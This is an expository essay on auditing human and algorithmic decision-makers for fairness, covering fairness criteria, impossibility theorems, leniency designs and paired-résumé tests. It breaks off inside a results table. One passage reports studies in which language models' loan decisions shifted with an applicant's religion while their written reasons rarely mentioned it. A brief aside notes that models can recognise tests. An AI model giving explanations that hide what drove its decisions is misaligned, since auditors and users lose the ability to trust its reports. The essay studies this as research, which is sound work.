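# Auditing People and Algorithms for Fairness with the Same Methods

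## What does it mean to hold a person and a model to the same fairness test?

A fairness audit examines decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or release before trial, to find out whether they treat groups differently without good reason. The groups are usually those covered by anti-discrimination law, defined by race, sex, religion or age. Auditors first studied decisions made by humans. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, recounts how the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered a kind of field experiment in the 1970s to see how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. Around the same time, researchers were arguing over what would make a school or employment test fair.

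In 2016 the argument moved to software, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction of each race went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct. The dispute, retold in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), set off a decade of technical work on fairness in algorithms, though little of that work depends on an algorithm making the decisions.

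### The decision-maker as a rule

Use the word decision-maker for whoever or whatever turns a case into a decision: a loan officer, a committee, a credit model, a judge with a risk score on the desk. A case arrives with features, X, such as income, debts and work history. It also carries a protected attribute, A, a characteristic such as race or sex across which the auditor will compare decisions. The decision-maker returns a decision, D, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some time later there may be a true outcome, Y, which is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. In one line:

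D = f(X, A)

Here f stands for whatever happens between the file and the answer, whether a model or a person decides. A model's f is a program that an auditor can run again, while a person's is an unwritten habit of judgement that may draw on facts missing from the file and may give a different answer on another day.

The set-up is also hard to apply because lenders rarely learn Y for the people they turn down. And it assumes that Y is fixed before the decision, but the decision can change Y. For example, a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely.

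### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, reduces them to three, each of which equalises a different share across groups. In the formulas below, P(D = 1 | A = 1) is the share of group 1 that gets a yes.

Statistical parity looks only at decisions. It holds when the selection rate, the share of a group that the decision-maker approves, invites or hires, is the same in both groups:

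P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2)

The usual complaint about this test is that it doesn't consider outcomes. A company could hire carefully from one group and carelessly from another and still pass, as long as it hired from both at the same rate. The people hired carelessly would then do worse at the job, leaving their group with a poor track record.

Separation, which computer scientists also call equalized odds, brings the outcome in. People who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must people who would default:

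P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 1 and y = 0

This makes Y the measure of who deserves a yes, so the criterion is only as good as Y. If the recorded outcome reflects past injustice, equal error rates measured against it are of little benefit to anyone.

Sufficiency starts from the decision and looks forward. Among people who got a yes, the same share of each group must succeed, and the same goes for people who got a no:

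P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = 2), for d = 1 and d = 0

Under sufficiency, a yes means the same thing whichever group receives it. Scores from ordinary machine learning tend to come close to sufficiency even when no one requires it, so a regulator who imposed it might change very little. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica objected that the scores failed separation, and Northpointe defended them with a version of sufficiency.

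### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 2 would repay it. The base rate, which is the share of a group that would succeed if selected, is then 60% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. In each group, the lender approves 80% of would-be repayers and 20% of would-be defaulters.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
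|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 80 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 120 |
| Would default, refused | 320 | 480 |
| All approvals | 560 | 440 |
| Share of the approved who repay | 86% | 73% |
| Share of the refused who would have repaid | 27% | 14% |

Separation holds because the 80% and 20% rates are the same for both groups. Statistical parity fails because the selection rates differ, at 56% and 44%. Their ratio is just under the four-fifths threshold that US employment guidelines use as a marker of adverse impact. Sufficiency also fails, both among the approved and among the refused.

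The failures support complaints from different groups. Group 2 can complain that it gets fewer loans. Someone who looked only at repayment might conclude that the lender held group 1 to a higher standard, because its approved borrowers repay more often. The lender can answer both complaints by saying that a creditworthy applicant had an 80% chance of approval regardless of group.

These criteria don't depend on who the lender was. With two groups, two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, the eight counts in the top four rows describe the whole situation. As *Classification* points out, these counts determine whether each criterion is met, without reference to the decision-maker's intent or inner workings. A loan officer who judges applicants by their handshake and a regression with a cutoff get the same verdicts if they produce the same counts.

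### Why different base rates force a conflict

Suppose the lender raises group 2's approvals from 440 to 560 to reach statistical parity. If it still approves 80% of that group's would-be repayers, all 120 extra loans go to people who will default, and it now approves 40% of group 2's defaulters, compared with 20% of group 1's. Distributing the extra loans differently would still change group 2's approval rate for repayers, defaulters, or both.

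Sufficiency has an even greater drawback. To match group 1, where 86% of approved applicants and 27% of refused applicants are creditworthy, the lender would have to cut group 2's approvals from 440 to about 218. Only 47% of group 2's creditworthy applicants would then get a loan, compared with 80% in group 1.

The algebra behind this is short. Write p for a group's base rate, t for the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, and e for the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Then:

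selection rate = t × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (t − e) × p

Separation means that t and e are the same in both groups, so the selection rates differ by (t − e) times the difference in base rates. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. The selection rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or if t equals e, which would mean the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers.

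For sufficiency it is easier to work in odds:

odds of repayment among the approved = (t / e) × p / (1 − p)

The lender's skill, t / e, multiplies each group's starting odds of repayment by four. Group 1 starts at 3 to 2 and ends at 6 to 1, or 86%. Group 2 starts at 2 to 3 and ends at 8 to 3, or 73%. The groups still differ because they started with different odds and the lender is equally skilled with both. The difference disappears if the lender makes no mistakes, so that everyone it approves repays and everyone it refuses would have defaulted.

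Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an equation of this kind to explain COMPAS's unequal error rates. Among the 6,150 defendants in her data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates were so far apart, any cutoff that made the high-risk label equally reliable for both races had to produce unequal error rates. Unless it had a far better predictor, Northpointe could fix the unequal error rates ProPublica complained about only by giving up the equal reliability it cited in its defence.

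Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the counterpart for scores that estimate a probability. They required that, within each group, the outcome occur at the rate the score predicts, and that people with the same true outcome get the same average score whichever group they are in. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The authors add that the result holds whether a person or a program assigns the scores.

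Matsui Smola and Smola have since given a single proof that, when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score cannot satisfy even two of the three criteria. They also show that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, because whenever the two groups' data differ at all, some comparison outside the checklist will reveal the difference. This second result depends on treating any difference in the data as possible unfairness, a strong assumption that the conflict among the three criteria does not require.

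The same tension appears in real credit data. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve figures from 2003 on about 174,000 people and assumes that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. A single cutoff for everyone is more profitable than separation, which is more profitable than statistical parity. Under statistical parity, the share of non-payers who would get credit is more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

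### Treatment, impact and motive

The eight counts leave out how the lender reached its decisions and why. Law and economics each have a pair of terms for this.

Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, which means that f gives a different answer when A changes and X stays the same. Disparate impact is a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification, so testing for it starts with the results and then considers the lender's reasons for the practice. Disparate impact is under dispute in US credit law. *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) page on its fair-lending regulation, includes an April 2026 rule that the credit statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two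 organisations challenged the change in court on October 29.

A decision-maker can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so that the two biases cancel and the selection rates come out equal. A recruiter could do the same by marking women up for their degrees and down for a career break. The lender in the example may have to use disparate treatment to satisfy separation, because keeping error rates equal across groups generally requires a different cutoff for each group.

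Hiding A from the decision-maker is a weak remedy, because many features that are each weakly correlated with group membership can together reveal it, whether in the browsing history given to a model or in a candidate's address and accent in an interview.

Economists sort discrimination by motive. Taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957, means holding one group to a tougher standard out of preference or animus, even when doing so leaves the discriminator worse off. A lender with this motive turns away borrowers from group 2 who would have made it money. Statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow theorized in the early 1970s, means using group membership as evidence about an individual's likely outcome. Suppose a lender has no animus, knows only each applicant's group, and lends whenever repayment is more likely than not. It approves all 1,000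 people in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 2, including the 400 who would have repaid.

The distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination matters for policy. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that competition between firms tends to wear down the first, whereas the clearest remedy for the second is better information about individuals. The report came out of a workshop held at Harvard by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US research body.

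Telling the two apart is hard, though. In an experiment by the economists Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships, and Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The gap looks like animus, but dealers may have been using race, rightly or wrongly, to guess how much a customer would pay. *Testing discrimination in practice* says the experiment tentatively supports that second explanation. The chapter makes little use of the distinction for automated systems, arguing that they have no tastes unless somebody programs prejudice into them. That seems right for a model that learns from repayments, but one that learns from loan officers' past approvals can pick up the officers' tastes.

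### Why use one test for both

One practical reason for a common test is that a bank considering replacing its underwriters with a model has to choose between two imperfect decision-makers, so it needs figures for both. Suppose the model approves 80% of group 1's creditworthy applicants and 74% of group 2's. The model fails separation, but if the underwriters approve 80% and 60%, it would still reduce the gap from 20 percentage points to 6. CCC points out that an algorithm can violate a fairness measure and still leave people no worse off than human decisions did, and cites a case in which automated résumé screening reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates.

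A person and a model with equal figures on a fairness test are still not interchangeable. CCC also observes that a model works at such a scale that errors which were once one person's quirks become systematic. If one underwriter misjudges an applicant, she can try another bank, but that is less likely to help if every bank has bought the same model.

The other reason is that a model trained on biased human decisions inherits the bias, and a test such as equalized odds may then miss it, as Yu, Xi and Shetty (2021) point out in *Differential Parity*. Suppose loan officers refuse half of group 2's creditworthy applicants, and a model trained on their files copies them exactly. An auditor with no repayment data might use the officers' decisions as the correct answers. Measured against those, the model makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds while still refusing half of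 group 2's creditworthy applicants. To find the fault, the auditor would have to test the officers by the same criteria.

### What the criteria leave open

None of this settles which criterion should apply. *fairmodels* (2021), which presents a software tool for detecting bias, uses sentencing to link each criterion to a point of view. Statistical parity suits society, which sees how many people from each group go to prison. Separation suits the defendant, who wants an innocent person's chance of acquittal to be the same in every group. Sufficiency suits the judge, who wants a conviction to be equally reliable for everyone. Yu and colleagues describe two colleges, one that admits students without regard to race or sex and one that admits the same percentage of every group. They call neither policy wrong, though a college generally cannot follow both.

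Public opinion does not settle which fairness criterion to use either. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) reports a survey in which men leaned slightly more towards statistical parity and women towards equalized odds, and people of the same ethnicity preferred different criteria in different countries. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorems support her at least in part, since they establish which combinations of criteria are impossible but give no reason to prefer one criterion to another. A legislature, a regulator or the institution itself has to choose. The same criterion then has to apply to both the person and the model, because a bank that holds its underwriters to statistical parity and its model to separation has not yet compared them.

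## What changes when the decision-maker is a person?

Suppose a bank settles on one criterion for its underwriters and its credit model. Collecting the figures is still a different job in the two cases. The model answers from the file alone, so D = f(X, A) describes it completely. An underwriter needs two more terms:

D = f(X, A, U, ε)

U is private information, or facts the decision-maker saw that are missing from the auditor's data, such as an answer in an interview or a letter from an employer. The last term, ε, stands for whatever makes the same underwriter decide differently on another day.

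### Rerunning the decision

An auditor who suspects that a credit model penalises women can change the sex on 10,000 files, leave everything else the same and run the model again. Testing ten more characteristics takes little extra work. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this method to test seven language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For each characteristic, a program wrote two versions of up to 2,500 applications, one with the characteristic and one without, and the researchers compared the models' decisions.

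An auditor can't test a human underwriter by giving her the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed. She would recognise the second copy and probably want her second answer to match her first. The auditor has to send the altered applications to different underwriters, or compare real applicants who differ in many ways besides sex.

The auditor can also question a human decision-maker. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a legal analysis, mentions affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, and says this kind of examination is almost certainly more costly than examining a decision model. It may also reveal little. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) observes that human decisions can be nearly as opaque to insiders as to outsiders, so an underwriter may sincerely not know why she refused someone.

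### Private information

Say two applicants have identical files and the underwriter approves only the one from group 1. This could be disparate treatment, or the successful applicant may have brought a letter confirming a pay rise that the file doesn't show. Over many such pairs, letters could produce the whole gap in approval rates between the groups. They could also hide disparate treatment. If group 2's applicants bring better letters and the underwriter discounts them, people with matching files can have equal approval rates even though she holds group 2 to a tougher standard.

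An auditor can at least check whether a human expert is using information missing from the recorded features. Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) that needs no model of how the expert thinks. The auditor pairs cases whose recorded features are identical, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two human decisions. She counts the errors in the shuffled decisions against the true outcomes, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. If the expert used only the recorded features, plus some noise, the two decisions in a pair are interchangeable and shuffling should make no systematic difference. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert used information that was not recorded.

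One study applied this test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. The recorded features were the nine inputs to a standard risk score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two patients' decisions changed the number of errors in only 44, because in every other pair the patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission and discharged the one who did not, a result that would almost never occur by chance.

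Yet the doctors were no more accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients when only about 42% needed it, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%. So an auditor can't infer from a person's lower accuracy that the person knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. A follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), found that human judgement can improve an algorithm's predictions on particular cases that can be identified in advance, even where the algorithm does better on average.

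The swap test has two limitations as a fairness audit. It can establish that private information exists, but a doctor may know things about every patient that aren't in the file and still admit one group more readily. The test also needs an outcome for both members of each pair, and a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Private information may also leave a decision unchanged. An underwriter might approve anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. If an interview raises her estimate for an applicant from 80% to 90%, her forecast has improved but her decision is the same. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measured how often this happens, using five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions and an image model's scores for the same X-rays. The radiologists' readings improved the predictions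 considerably. When a miss and a false alarm counted as equally bad, the readings that improved a prediction most also tended to be the most valuable for the decision. The researchers then counted a false alarm as five times as bad as a miss, so that treatment made sense only above a probability of five-sixths. With that weighting, the readings had no estimated value for any decision in 18 of the 25 combinations of reader and condition. Even where reader and model disagreed most, 97% of readings would not have changed the decision.

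A bank that defends an approval gap by citing what its underwriters learn in interviews must therefore show that the interviews moved applicants across the cutoff, and did so more favourably for group 1.

### Unstated aims

The designer of a credit model writes down where the cutoff lies. With a person, the auditor has to infer it. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, set out a simple model of a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. The judge bears a cost a for releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear, and a cost b for detaining someone who would have done neither. She gains c from detaining someone who would have. She does best to detain whenever the probability of misconduct reaches

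τ = b / (a + b + c)

A judge with a = b = 1 and c = 0 has a threshold of one half. A judge who fears bad headlines might set a = 3, which lowers the threshold to one quarter. The two judges could read the evidence equally well and still disagree about every defendant whose risk lies between 25% and 50%.

In these terms, a judge with a taste for discrimination has a lower τ for one group. But τ may also vary for other reasons. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose view of the costs depends on the size of the loan. If group 2 tends to ask for larger loans, its applicants will face a tougher cutoff on average, even if the lender never considers their group.

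Feng and colleagues also show that if the costs of errors may vary freely from case to case, some set of costs will justify any pattern of errors, even that of a decision-maker who flags the half of cases with the lowest risk and passes over the half with the highest. An auditor therefore can't use error rates alone to refute an underwriter who says she had her reasons. Feng and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each person applies one cutoff to every case. A fairness auditor can't fully adopt that assumption, because she is looking for cutoffs that differ by group. The auditor has to get the legitimate reasons for varying the cutoff stated beforehand, and then compare groups among cases where the same reason applies.

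### Inconsistency and small caseloads

People also decide similar cases differently for no good reason. Alur and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, which found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team.

Noise of this kind makes single comparisons nearly worthless. Suppose an underwriter approves otherwise identical applicants 80% of the time if they are from group 1 and 70% of the time if they are from group 2. If she reviews one applicant from each group and the two decisions are independent, she will approve only the applicant from group 1 in 24% of pairs and treat the two alike in 62%. In the remaining 14%, she will approve only the applicant from group 2, which wrongly suggests a bias against group 1. Her discrimination appears only as the difference between the 24% and the 14%, so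 detecting it takes many pairs.

Most people don't decide enough cases for an audit to judge them reliably as individuals. Feng and colleagues used records from a Chinese programme of health checks for couples planning a pregnancy. The records cover 1.14 million couples and 28,716 doctors, or about 40 couples per doctor, and only 584 doctors had assessed more than 300. The more patients a doctor had seen, the more likely the researchers' test was to rate her worse than their algorithm, apparently because the evidence against her was stronger and not because she was less able. An audit that singled out individual underwriters would likewise flag the busiest first.

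Nor do people hold still while someone measures them. An underwriter who knows that an audit is under way may take more trouble over group 2's files until it ends, which makes decisions from before the announcement better evidence. (Language models can sometimes recognise a test as well.)

### Leniency as a natural experiment

Human decision-makers vary, so an auditor can compare them with one another, which isn't possible with a single model. In 1932 criminologists in New Jersey compared judges who received convicted defendants at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of them and the most lenient 33.6%, as Chyn and colleagues recount. Because random assignment gave the judges similar defendants, the 24-point gap reflected differences between the judges.

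Leniency is how often a decision-maker says yes to comparable cases. It is measurable only if decision-makers receive comparable cases, and routine administration often ensures that they do. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain in *Leniency Designs* that some institutions assign cases at random to be fair, while in others the rota has much the same effect. This second arrangement is called quasi-random assignment. For example, which loan officer gets a file may depend on who was on shift, not on the applicant.

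This creates a natural experiment. Some applicants would get a loan from the lenient officer but not from the strict one, and chance decides which officer they meet. A double standard would show in these borderline cases, and an auditor can use them to estimate how refused applicants would have fared. Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use such variation, on subjects from bankruptcy to foster care, mostly to measure how a decision affects people's later lives.

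The method rests on conditions that an auditor has to check:

- **Random assignment.** It fails if some judges specialise in certain crimes or always sit on certain days.
- **Exclusion.** The decision-maker may affect the outcome only through the decision under study. A judge who both rules on detention and appoints the defence lawyer breaks this condition if the lawyer affects the outcome.
- **Monotonicity.** In its strict form, anyone whom the stricter officer would approve, the more lenient one would approve too.

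Monotonicity is an awkward assumption in a fairness audit because an officer who is generous overall but hard on group 2 violates it, and she is the person the auditor hopes to find. Measuring leniency separately within each group removes that problem but makes the samples smaller. Officers who pick up on different private information can also violate monotonicity, and splitting the sample doesn't fix that.

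A single model with a fixed cutoff offers no such experiment, because every applicant with the same file gets the same answer. A bank could create one by varying the cutoff at random, but it would have to approve some loans it expects to lose money on.

### The aggregation error

The same variety undermines a common way of comparing people with a model. As before, t is the share of would-be repayers whom a lender approves, and e is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. A model that scores applicants can reach many combinations of t and e, because lowering its cutoff raises both. Plotting t against e for every cutoff gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because a sensible model approves the safest applicants first.

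Researchers often plot the average t and e of a group of people on the same chart. If the point falls below the model's curve, they conclude that the model is better than the people at telling good cases from bad. Feng and colleagues show that this conclusion can be wrong for every person in the group.

In this example, two underwriters, one strict and one lenient, each see 100 applicants who would repay and 100 who would default. The last column gives the share of repayers the model approves when its cutoff is set to approve the same share of defaulters as the underwriter does.

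| | Defaulters approved (e) | Repayers approved (t) | Model's t at the same e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict underwriter | 10% | 54% | 50% |
| Lenient underwriter | 60% | 94% | 90% |
| Average of the two | 35% | 74% | 80% |

Each underwriter beats the model by four points, and their average loses to it by six. The cause is the bend in the curve. Averaging the model's own results at the two outer cutoffs gives 70%, ten points short of the 80% it reaches at the middle one, and the underwriters' four-point advantage can't make up the difference. In symbols, if the model's curve is t = g(e), then

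½ g(e₁) + ½ g(e₂) < g(½ e₁ + ½ e₂)

whenever the curve bends strictly downwards and e₁ and e₂ differ. Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality.

The pooled figure does measure what the bank would gain by replacing both underwriters with the model. At the model's middle cutoff, the bank would lend to 160 of the 200 repayers instead of 148, and still to 70 defaulters. The gain comes from applying one standard to every applicant. But the underwriters are the better judges of applicants here, so giving the two of them a common cutoff might serve the bank even better. Feng and colleagues found that inconsistent cutoffs worsen results even with no people involved. When they replaced every doctor with their algorithm but let the cutoff differ from doctor to doctor, the combined result fell below the algorithm's own curve.

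In their data, however, only a small fraction of the 584 doctors individually lay above the algorithm's curve, so averaging was not the main reason the doctors did badly. When the researchers required strong evidence that a doctor was better than the algorithm, six or seven qualified. An auditor has to plot the individuals to find out whether a group's poor result comes mainly from averaging or from the individuals' own performance.

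Pooling decisions can also create a fairness failure that no individual committed. Suppose both underwriters treat the two groups identically, but the strict one works in a branch that handles 80% of group 2's applicants and 20% of group 1's. Across the bank, 86% of group 1's creditworthy applicants get a loan and only 62% of group 2's do. Separation therefore fails for the bank by 24 points, even though it holds for each underwriter. The bank still has a problem to fix, because group 2's creditworthy applicants are refused more often, but retraining its underwriters against prejudice would not fix it.

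### The case for disclosure

If people are this hard to examine, replacing them with algorithms might make discrimination easier to catch. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is true in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. In their model, a regulator oversees many firms that select people, for example by hiring. Some firms practise taste-based discrimination against the disadvantaged group. The regulator doesn't know which ones, and she knows less than the firms do about which characteristics predict good work. She can only ban the use of particular characteristics.

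A regulator can ban the use of group membership in decisions, which resembles the legal rule against disparate treatment. A discriminating firm then has an incentive to use every other characteristic it can, including ones it believes don't predict performance, because each helps it guess who belongs to the group. Banning those characteristics too would hurt firms that don't discriminate and find some of them useful for predicting performance. Rambachan and colleagues call this the "flexibility tradeoff", and in their model some discrimination always remains.

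If a firm doesn't disclose its algorithm, the regulator can't tell whether it uses postcodes because they predict performance or because they predict race, so she has to fall back on the rules she applies to people. To change this, the firm has to disclose the training data, the training procedure and the decision rule. She can then use the data to check for herself whether postcodes predict performance, and the procedure and rule to see whether the firm distorted the predictions or set a different bar for one group. This means she can let firms use any characteristic that predicts the outcome, and require firms facing the same applicants and the same kind of work to choose in the same way. In the model, this policy reduces discrimination to zero.

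That result depends on the generous assumptions that applicants with the same relevant characteristics perform equally well whatever their group, and that the regulator wants only to end discrimination. This part of the analysis also sets aside bias in the recorded outcome, so a firm that disclosed everything and accurately predicted its managers' biased reviews would pass. The argument is strongest where the outcome is an objective fact, such as whether a borrower repaid.

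### Does the argument hold for language models?

Rambachan and colleagues had in mind a model that learns from a firm's own records to predict one outcome. A bank that uses a general-purpose language model to assess loan applications is instead relying on a model that learned from vast amounts of text, mostly unrelated to the bank's borrowers. Its decision rule consists of billions of numerical weights plus the bank's written instructions. A regulator could receive all of these and still not know which characteristics lead the model to rate an applicant as likely to repay.

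Unlike a credit score, a language model can write out reasons for its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether an auditor can rely on those reasons. They looked for characteristics that changed a model's decisions but that the model cited as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions that changed. Religion was one such characteristic. When Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, assessed 2,500 loan applications, adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in about 12% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it refused one applicant, citing his debts relative to income, and approved the other on the ground that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

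The researchers also found that some models responded to how formally an applicant wrote, again without giving it as a reason. These effects are small, and for about a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Not all of them are unfair, since a recruiter may have good reason to prefer a candidate who speaks Spanish. The written reasons were still useful, because in most of the other combinations of model and characteristic in their results, the model cited the characteristic openly. But an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the effect of religion on loans.

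She would have found it by rerunning the applications, as the researchers did. For language models, then, disclosure helps a regulator more by permitting experiments than by letting her read the components. Experiments are possible only if the model still exists. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* makes it a condition that firms store every component of an algorithm and open it to examination. A bank that rents a language model would have to keep, or make its supplier keep, the exact version, instructions and settings used for each decision. If the supplier retires that version, an auditor cannot rerun last year's refusals, just as she could not rerun those of an underwriter who has left the bank.

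## What happens when people and models judge applications that differ only in the name?

An auditor can't hand a recruiter the same application twice, but she can write the applications herself and send them to many recruiters. A paired-application test compares responses to applications alike in all but a cue to group membership, usually the applicant's name. It removes the problem of private information, because the auditor has written everything the employer sees. A language model can read the same applications, so researchers have used the design on both people and models, mostly in hiring. (Lenders check identities and credit files, so invented borrowers don't get far.)

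### How the test works

Older tests sent trained pairs of actors to job interviews. The actors knew what the experiment was for, and no two of them matched in every respect. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending only paper:

1. They wrote résumés based on those of real job seekers and matched them to newspaper job ads.
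2. They picked first names that were far more common among Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people did not read as expected.
3. For each ad they usually chose four résumés, and chance decided which two got Black-sounding names.
4. They counted the employers' phone calls and emails offering an interview.

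Four copies of one résumé would have revealed the experiment, so the résumés sent to each employer differed in more than the name. Names were assigned at random, which made the résumés under each name equally strong on average. A model that keeps no memory between requests can be given résumés that are identical except for the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 24,024 pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair applied for the same job with the same education, work history, age and sex, one under a distinctively white name and the other under a distinctively Black one. Among n such pairs, let a be the number in which both candidates get a yes, b the number in which only the white-coded name does, and c the number in which only the Black-coded name does. The gap between the two selection rates is

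(a + b) / n − (a + c) / n = (b − c) / n

A pair of applications that gets two yeses or two noes affects both groups' success rates equally, so only pairs with different answers can show which group the decision-maker favours.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the split is from even:

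χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation here.

The pairs with matching answers still affect the size of the gap. If the same 1,396 split pairs had been among 240,240 pairs, the test statistic would be identical but the gap would be 0.2 points. The test also assumes that pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs. They therefore checked the result by resampling whole postings, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

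### What employers did

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, or about one per 10 applications, while those with Black-sounding names received callbacks 6.45% of the time, or about one per 15. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names.

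Counted by ad, 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, but that includes the 83% who called nobody. Among the remaining 12%, 111 favoured the white-sounding names and 46 the Black-sounding ones. With each ad treated as a single pair, McNemar's statistic is about 26, again far beyond what chance would explain. The 46 employers didn't necessarily prefer Black applicants, since the résumés differed and a recruiter's inconsistency can produce some splits in either direction.

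In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, typically four pairs to each job, with a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. After adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics, the researchers estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

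That gap is proportionally smaller than the 50% reported in 2004. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may discriminate less. Their applicants also heard back far more often, so the same gap in percentage points is proportionally smaller. The gap also varied widely between companies.

These are benchmarks for employers rather than strictly for unaided people, because the 2022 applications went through company websites that may have used screening software. Kline and colleagues found that the gap varied little between outside suppliers of hiring websites, so they think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between firms. The gap was much smaller at firms whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, which suggests that it depends partly on how a company organises its recruiting.

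### What language models did

In the first such test in lending, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. They stated the race outright instead of hinting at it with a name. GPT-4 Turbo, their main model, recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for identical white applicants, and 13.3 percentage points less often when credit scores were low. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap, though a smaller gap in interest rates remained.

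Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. They told each one to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to one candidate at a time. Results for six of the models appear below. A positive gap means the model favoured white-coded names.

| Model and release | Share of yes answers | Yes to white-coded name only | Yes to Black-coded name only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
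|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
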